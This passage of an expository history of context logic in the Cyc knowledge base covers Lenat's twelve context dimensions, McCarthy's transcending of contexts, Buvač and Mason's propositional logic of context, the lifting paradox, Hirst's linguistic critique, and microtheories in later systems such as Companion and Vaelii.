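| Argument preference | expert arguments before novice ones |
| Justification | taken on faith |
| "Let's" (local assumptions) | let X be a person and Y that person's height |

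Lenat was still changing his list of dimensions as he wrote the paper. In the summary, the twelfth dimension is "anthropacity", meaning the sort of world a context presupposes, for example one with people in it. In the body of the paper, he rejects it as a dimension and replaces it with "Let's".

A context about daytime driving in rural America in the 1920s can be specified with only five coordinates (time, type of time, place, type of place and topic), so it doesn't need a name. Even ten values on each of the twelve dimensions would give a trillion possible regions, hardly any of them worth naming. Assumptions that fit none of the dimensions, such as a particular temperature, can be listed separately.

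Lenat illustrates the time dimension with the statement "Fred owns Spot", where Fred owned Spot only from 1945 to 1950. One function picks out what is true throughout a period, and another picks out what is true at some moment in it. The statement is true throughout 1948 and false throughout 1908. Because Fred acquired Spot halfway through the 1940s, neither the statement nor its negation is true throughout that decade, but each is true at some moment in it.

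The context of things true at some time in the 1940s therefore contains a statement and its negation. The two don't conflict, because they are true at different moments, but a program that reasoned normally in that context could derive anything. Lenat warns that most rules of inference are unsafe there. A program can still safely combine one of the context's statements with something true throughout the decade. If Fred owned a dog at some time in the 1940s, and all dog owners paid a tax throughout the decade, then Fred paid the tax at some time in the decade.

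The dimensions would also reduce the computation needed for many cases of lifting. Whatever is true throughout the 1920s is true throughout 1925, which a program can establish by comparing two pairs of dates. In the example of the icy road, if the driving rule is true throughout one region of the space and the fact about ice is true throughout another, the conclusion is true wherever the two regions overlap. A program then only has to check whether the question falls inside the overlap. This works well for time and place, but Lenat found lifting extremely tricky for modality. Comparing regions does not settle, for instance, whether Captain Kirk remembers Bill Clinton's election.

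### How much of the scheme Cycorp built

Lenat's paper is partly a description and partly a plan. Cyc already had some of the vocabulary for time but lacked some of the terms he uses for space. At least six years later, Kahlert and Sullivan reported that time was the only additional dimension anyone had tackled.

Kahlert and Sullivan illustrate the use of time intervals with the Gospel of Matthew, in which Jesus lives first in Bethlehem, then in Egypt and then in Nazareth. If an engineer puts "Jesus lives in Bethlehem" straight into the microtheory for the gospel, it wrongly applies to the whole story. They instead attach an interval to it, from 7 BC to 3 BC. Where the dates are unknown, an event in the story can serve as the interval, so "Jesus lives in Egypt" holds while the family is hiding there.

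By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, according to Lenat and Marcus, compared with hundreds in 1989 and thousands in 1998. The square-root rule would suggest about 5,500 for 30 million assertions, so the number was of the right order, but the average size of a context doesn't show how large the biggest ones were. The count would have been higher without functions such as IntersectContexts, which produce contexts from others as needed. Lenat and Marcus mention contexts for times, places, cultures, activities and beliefs. These correspond to several of the twelve dimensions, but named microtheories could also cover them under the old scheme, so they are weak evidence that Cycorp built the rest of the space.

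Lenat and Marcus still call the problem of C1, C2 and C3 one of the most important things for Cyc's rules about contexts to handle, but they don't give the rules. Lenat had hoped in 1998 that placing statements in contexts would become automatic, but people still checked by hand which microtheories each new axiom should go into. A software tool pointed out when a new assertion seemed to contradict an existing one, which often showed that the two belonged in different contexts.

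## Criticism, later logics and later uses, from 1993 on

In the notes on contexts he published in 1993, McCarthy replaced his notation holds(p, C) with Guha's ist(c, p), explaining that Guha had built ist into Cyc and that his own notation was easy to change. He did not think anyone could specify how he and Guha had influenced each other.

### Entering, leaving and transcending a context

In McCarthy's drafts of the 1980s, a program could enter a context, reason there with plain statements and leave again. The 1993 paper extends this to statements with "all" and "some", using a predicate present(c, x) for the things that exist in a context. If everything present in a context about a kitchen is clean, a program that enters this context can write "everything is clean". If it then finds in the context that something is broken, it can conclude when it leaves only that something present in that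 context is broken. McCarthy was unsure about the details. He modelled the steps on the way people use an interactive theorem prover, and doubted that programs reasoning on their own would work like that.

McCarthy's most ambitious aim was a system that never gets permanently stuck with the concepts it has. He supposes that a program always works inside some outer context c₀, which it normally leaves unmentioned. If the program believes p, it can infer ist(c₀, p), a statement that belongs to a new context outside c₀, called c₋₁. McCarthy called this step transcending the context, and the program can repeat it any number of times.

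The step is useful only when c₋₁ drops an assumption of c0. Otherwise the new statements are just longer versions of the old ones. For example, the meanings of "on" and "above" in c0 may depend on gravity, and in c₋₁ the program could allow for places without it. People can do this, but not easily. They thought about weightlessness long before space travel, but Jules Verne wrongly supposed that travellers to the moon would feel the earth's pull up to a certain point and the moon's pull after it.

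McCarthy admitted that when and how a system should transcend its context was an entirely open subject. He had promised to show that the infinite series of outer contexts was harmless, but Surav thought McCarthy had ignored it. A program would also need some way to stop moving outwards and decide that it could not solve the problem.

### Buvač and Mason's logic

In *Propositional Logic of Context* (1993), Saša Buvač and Ian Mason took on the smaller task of adding ist to propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no variables. Each context has its own vocabulary, as in Guha's logic. They model a context as a set of possible states, each of which makes the statements in the context's vocabulary true or false. A statement is true in the context if it is true in all of these states.

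Take a context c about a road, with the two statements "icy" and "dangerous", and three possible states:

- The road is icy and dangerous.
- The road is not icy but is dangerous.
- The road is neither icy nor dangerous.

"If icy, then dangerous" is true in all three states, so it is true in c. "Icy" is true in only one of them, so ist(c, icy) and ist(c, not icy) are both false, which means c does not determine whether it is icy. This explains precisely why "A or B is tall" can be true in a context that does not determine which of them is tall.

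Under one axiom of the logic, if "p is true in c2, or q" is true in c1, then at least one of the two halves must be true in c1. If q is "p is not true in c2", the whole statement is true by logic alone, so c1 always settles whether p is true in c2. A context can therefore leave open whether the road is icy, but not what is true in another context. This is reasonable for microtheories that engineers can inspect. It is less suitable for beliefs, since Fred could be unsure whether the road is icy but never whether Joe believes it is.

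What is true in a context can also depend on which context it is viewed from. Buvač and Mason's example, which Surav retells, is the Tweety context. In the literature on nonmonotonic reasoning, Tweety is the stock example of a bird that may or may not fly, while in the cartoons Tweety is the bird that Sylvester the cat chases. The logic therefore evaluates a statement relative to a sequence of contexts, such as "Tweety, as seen from the cartoons". Buvač and Mason first built the system without an outermost context, then showed that adding one simplifies the mathematics. Guha had been inclined to assume an outermost context by default for a different reason, so that fewer lifting axioms would be needed.

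Buvač and Mason proved that their logic is sound (it proves only formulas that are true in every model) and complete (it proves all of them). It is also decidable, so a program can always work out whether a formula is provable. Checking whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. For logics with several modal operators (such as "Fred believes that"), the same problem is usually PSPACE-complete, which most researchers think is harder.

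These results cover only part of what Guha wanted. His lifting axioms contain variables, as in the rule about happy(x), and propositional logic has none. Buvac's *Quantificational Logic of Context* (1996) added variables, which allow formulas about all contexts with some property, and outlined a proof of completeness. The resulting logic is undecidable, as predicate calculus is. The proofs also do not show that lifting in Cyc was sound, because they concern strict reasoning and Guha's lifting rules are defaults.

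### A paradox of lifting

Surav reports a more serious objection from Giuseppe Attardi and Maria Simi, who argued that McCarthy's and Guha's lifting rules give ist the properties from which the logician Richard Montague had derived a contradiction.

A simple version of the argument uses a context c that exchanges statements freely with the outer context. Two rules describe the exchange:

- If p is true in c, then p.
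- If the outer context proves p, then p is true in c.

If the language also treats sentences as objects, so that a sentence can refer to itself, one can construct a sentence D equivalent to "D is not true in c".

1. Assume that D is true in c. By the first rule, D follows. But D is equivalent to "D is not true in c", which contradicts the assumption. So D is not true in c.
2. This conclusion is equivalent to D, so the outer context has now proved D.
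3. By the second rule, D is true in c, which contradicts step 1.

Few microtheories would exchange everything in this way, but transcending a context comes close, because McCarthy treats p as equivalent to ist(c0, p). The two remain separate because ist(c0, p) belongs to c₋₁ and not to c0. The series of outer contexts that Surav found unconvincing therefore has a use.

Surav gives the same remedy for lifting in general, which is to state lifting axioms only in an outer context, where Guha had already put them. The objection probably shows that this has to be a rule of the logic, not just a convention that engineers follow.

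Attardi and Simi (1995) built a logic with such a restriction. It replaces contexts with viewpoints, which are sets of sentences, and "A is true in a viewpoint" means that A is provable from those sentences. A rule of reflection lets a program use what it has proved about a viewpoint. If one can prove from viewpoint v1 that A is provable from viewpoint v2, then A is provable from v1 and v2 together. But a program may record that A is provable from a viewpoint only if it proved A without using reflection. This restriction blocks the paradox at step 3, because the proof of D used the first rule, which is a form of reflection. Buvač and Mason instead avoid the paradox by making ist an operator on sentences, like "not", in a language that has no way to construct D.

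Other researchers also moved lifting to a separate level. *A Reflective Proof System for Reasoning in Contexts* describes a proof program that can become an outer context, where specialized axioms carry out the lifting. Fausto Giunchiglia used bridge rules, rules of inference whose premises and conclusion may belong to different contexts. One such rule takes "P implies Q" from one context and P from a second, and adds Q to a third. This is the inference that Cyc could not make in Lenat's example about C1, C2 and C3. Bouquet and Serafini compared the two approaches in *On the difference between bridge rules and lifting axioms* (2003). Lifting axioms have the advantage that a program can reason about them, because they are ordinary statements in the outer context.

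### Hirst's objection from language

While the logicians wanted to repair the theory of contexts, Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist at the University of Toronto, thought a general theory of context was a mistake. In *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997), he compared contexts to stressors. A traffic jam is a stressor only if the driver finds it stressful, so nobody can identify stressors by examining the things themselves. Similarly, almost anything can be a context, but only if it affects how someone interprets something. McCarthy and Buvač declined to define contexts, yet assumed they were all objects of one type, which a program could enter, leave and nest.

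Lifting axioms also require someone to decide in advance which contexts exist and how they relate. Hirst argued that people in conversation construct the context as they go. During his first presidential campaign, Ross Perot warned of a "giant sucking sound" as American jobs went to Mexico. Three years later, Jesse Jackson used the phrase about young people going to prison, in an article that had not mentioned Perot or NAFTA. Jackson made Perot's remark part of the context by repeating three words. An engineer could write a lifting axiom for this allusion after the fact, but could hardly have anticipated it.

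Hirst also criticized an example in which Buvač used contexts to choose the right meaning of "bank" in "Vanja is getting money at a bank". As far as Hirst could tell, the method worked only because it assumed that "get", "money" and "at" had one meaning each. He thought it would fail if "at" became "from".

Hirst accepted contexts for formal knowledge bases. One of McCarthy's examples shows why they work better there. General Electric and the US Air Force each have a database of jet engine prices, but the prices rest on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. To compare them, a program can use lifting rules to translate both databases into a third context, where each price is listed with what it includes. Each database's assumptions stay the same from query to query, so someone can write the rules in advance.

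Much of Cyc is closer to the databases than to Jackson's article, so the objection matters less there than for Lenat's hope that Cyc would learn from text. Guha's problem solving contexts partly meet the objection, because Cyc builds one for each new question, but Cyc still has to fill them from existing microtheories. Hirst argued that interpretation uses broad knowledge but only shallow reasoning, and so does not need a very general theory. This was his answer to the claim that a single theory should cover both because understanding language requires a knowledge base anyway.

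### Four kinds of context and data from the web

In *Varieties of Contexts*, Guha and McCarthy (2003) no longer treated all contexts alike. They reviewed examples from the literature and distinguished projection, approximation, ambiguity and mental state contexts, which tend to need different kinds of lifting rules.

A projection context leaves out something it holds fixed, as the theory of "above" leaves out the situation, so lifting has to add it back as an argument. Naive physics is an approximation context. Lifting one of its conclusions into a more exact theory is safe only where the approximation is good enough, and adding an argument does not ensure that. In an ambiguity context, "bank" may mean a financial institution, and lifting has to replace it with a word that has only that meaning. Fred's beliefs are a mental state context. If Fred believes that it is raining, a program should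 usually not lift "it is raining" out of that context.

The difficulty with the jet engine prices became common once websites started to publish data for programs to combine. In 2004 Guha, Rob McCool and Richard Fikes addressed it in "Contexts for the Semantic Web". They had found that combining data from two sites can cause errors even when both use the same vocabulary, because the sites make different assumptions. For example, one site may list the current holder of an office without a date, while another lists everyone who has held it. They proposed treating each source as a context and collecting the data in another context, with changes where the sources differ. This is much like filling a problem solving context, but they wanted a simpler mechanism than those in AI because it would have to handle large amounts of data.

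Guha's influence on web standards is well documented, but it comes mostly from work other than his contexts. With Dan Brickley he edited RDF Schema, the basic vocabulary for RDF, a standard format for data on the web. An RDF statement has a subject, a property and a value, with no place for a context. Later standards let publishers name a set of RDF statements, called a named graph. Other statements can refer to a named graph, as they can to a microtheory, but the 2014 RDF standard has no lifting rules and does not specify what it means for a statement to be in a named graph. Publishers also had a simpler reason to want named graphs, to record where data came from. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the idea came from Guha.

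### Microtheories in recent systems

Companion, from Northwestern University, draws on Cyc much more clearly. It is a cognitive architecture, a general design for programs that learn, reason and talk with people. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) cites Guha's dissertation for microtheories. Companion's knowledge base, NextKB, grew out of OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc, and has over 700,000 facts in 1,300 microtheories.

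In Companion, as in Cyc, a query uses only one microtheory and what it inherits through genlMt, but a Companion microtheory cannot override anything it inherits. Nakos and Forbus say that this makes it much simpler to work out what is true in each microtheory. Engineers must therefore keep a general microtheory free of anything that does not hold in every microtheory that inherits from it.

Companion also has a simple way to combine knowledge from separate microtheories, using a temporary "scratchpad" microtheory that can inherit rules from one and facts from another. It could take the rule about icy roads from C1 and the weather report from C2. It would inherit the whole report, but that does less harm in a microtheory made for one task. Nakos and Forbus don't describe any lifting axioms that rewrite statements as they move between microtheories.

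They report that microtheories greatly reduce the work of deduction, because the program tries only the rules available in the current microtheory. Looking up a fact probably benefits less, because the database first finds every fact that matches the query and then discards those from other microtheories.

Microtheories did not meet all of Companion's needs. One application collects event listings from a university department's website every night and has to remove outdated versions. A microtheory shows the context in which a fact holds, but not its source. The developers therefore added a separate record of each fact's source and date, which lets them remove one night's listings without clearing the microtheory.

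Lifting is still difficult in another reasoning program with Cyc-style contexts, Vaelii. Its undated documentation, *Contexts*, explains why the program restricts which contexts users can lift facts into. Suppose Rex is a dog in context A and a mouse in context B, and neither context can use the other's facts. Each fact passes the check for contradictions in its own context. If the program copied both into a third context, Rex would be a dog and a mouse there, and no check would have compared the two facts. Vaelii therefore normally lifts facts only into a context that all the others inherit from. The first copy is then available everywhere, so the program detects the conflict when someone enters the second fact. Vaelii also still has Lenat's problem with C1, C2 and C3, since it draws no conclusion from facts that no single context can use together.

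The word "microtheory" also appears in work on language models. In "From Models to Microtheories" (2025), Nathaniel Weir and colleagues ask a language model for sentences that support its answers to questions on a topic, then reduce these to a short set without repetition. They call the result a microtheory, by analogy with the logical microtheories of the Cyc tradition. Like a Cyc microtheory, it is a small theory of one topic whose statements work together to yield answers. But its statements are English sentences, and the method has no counterpart to ist, inheritance or lifting in Guha's logic.
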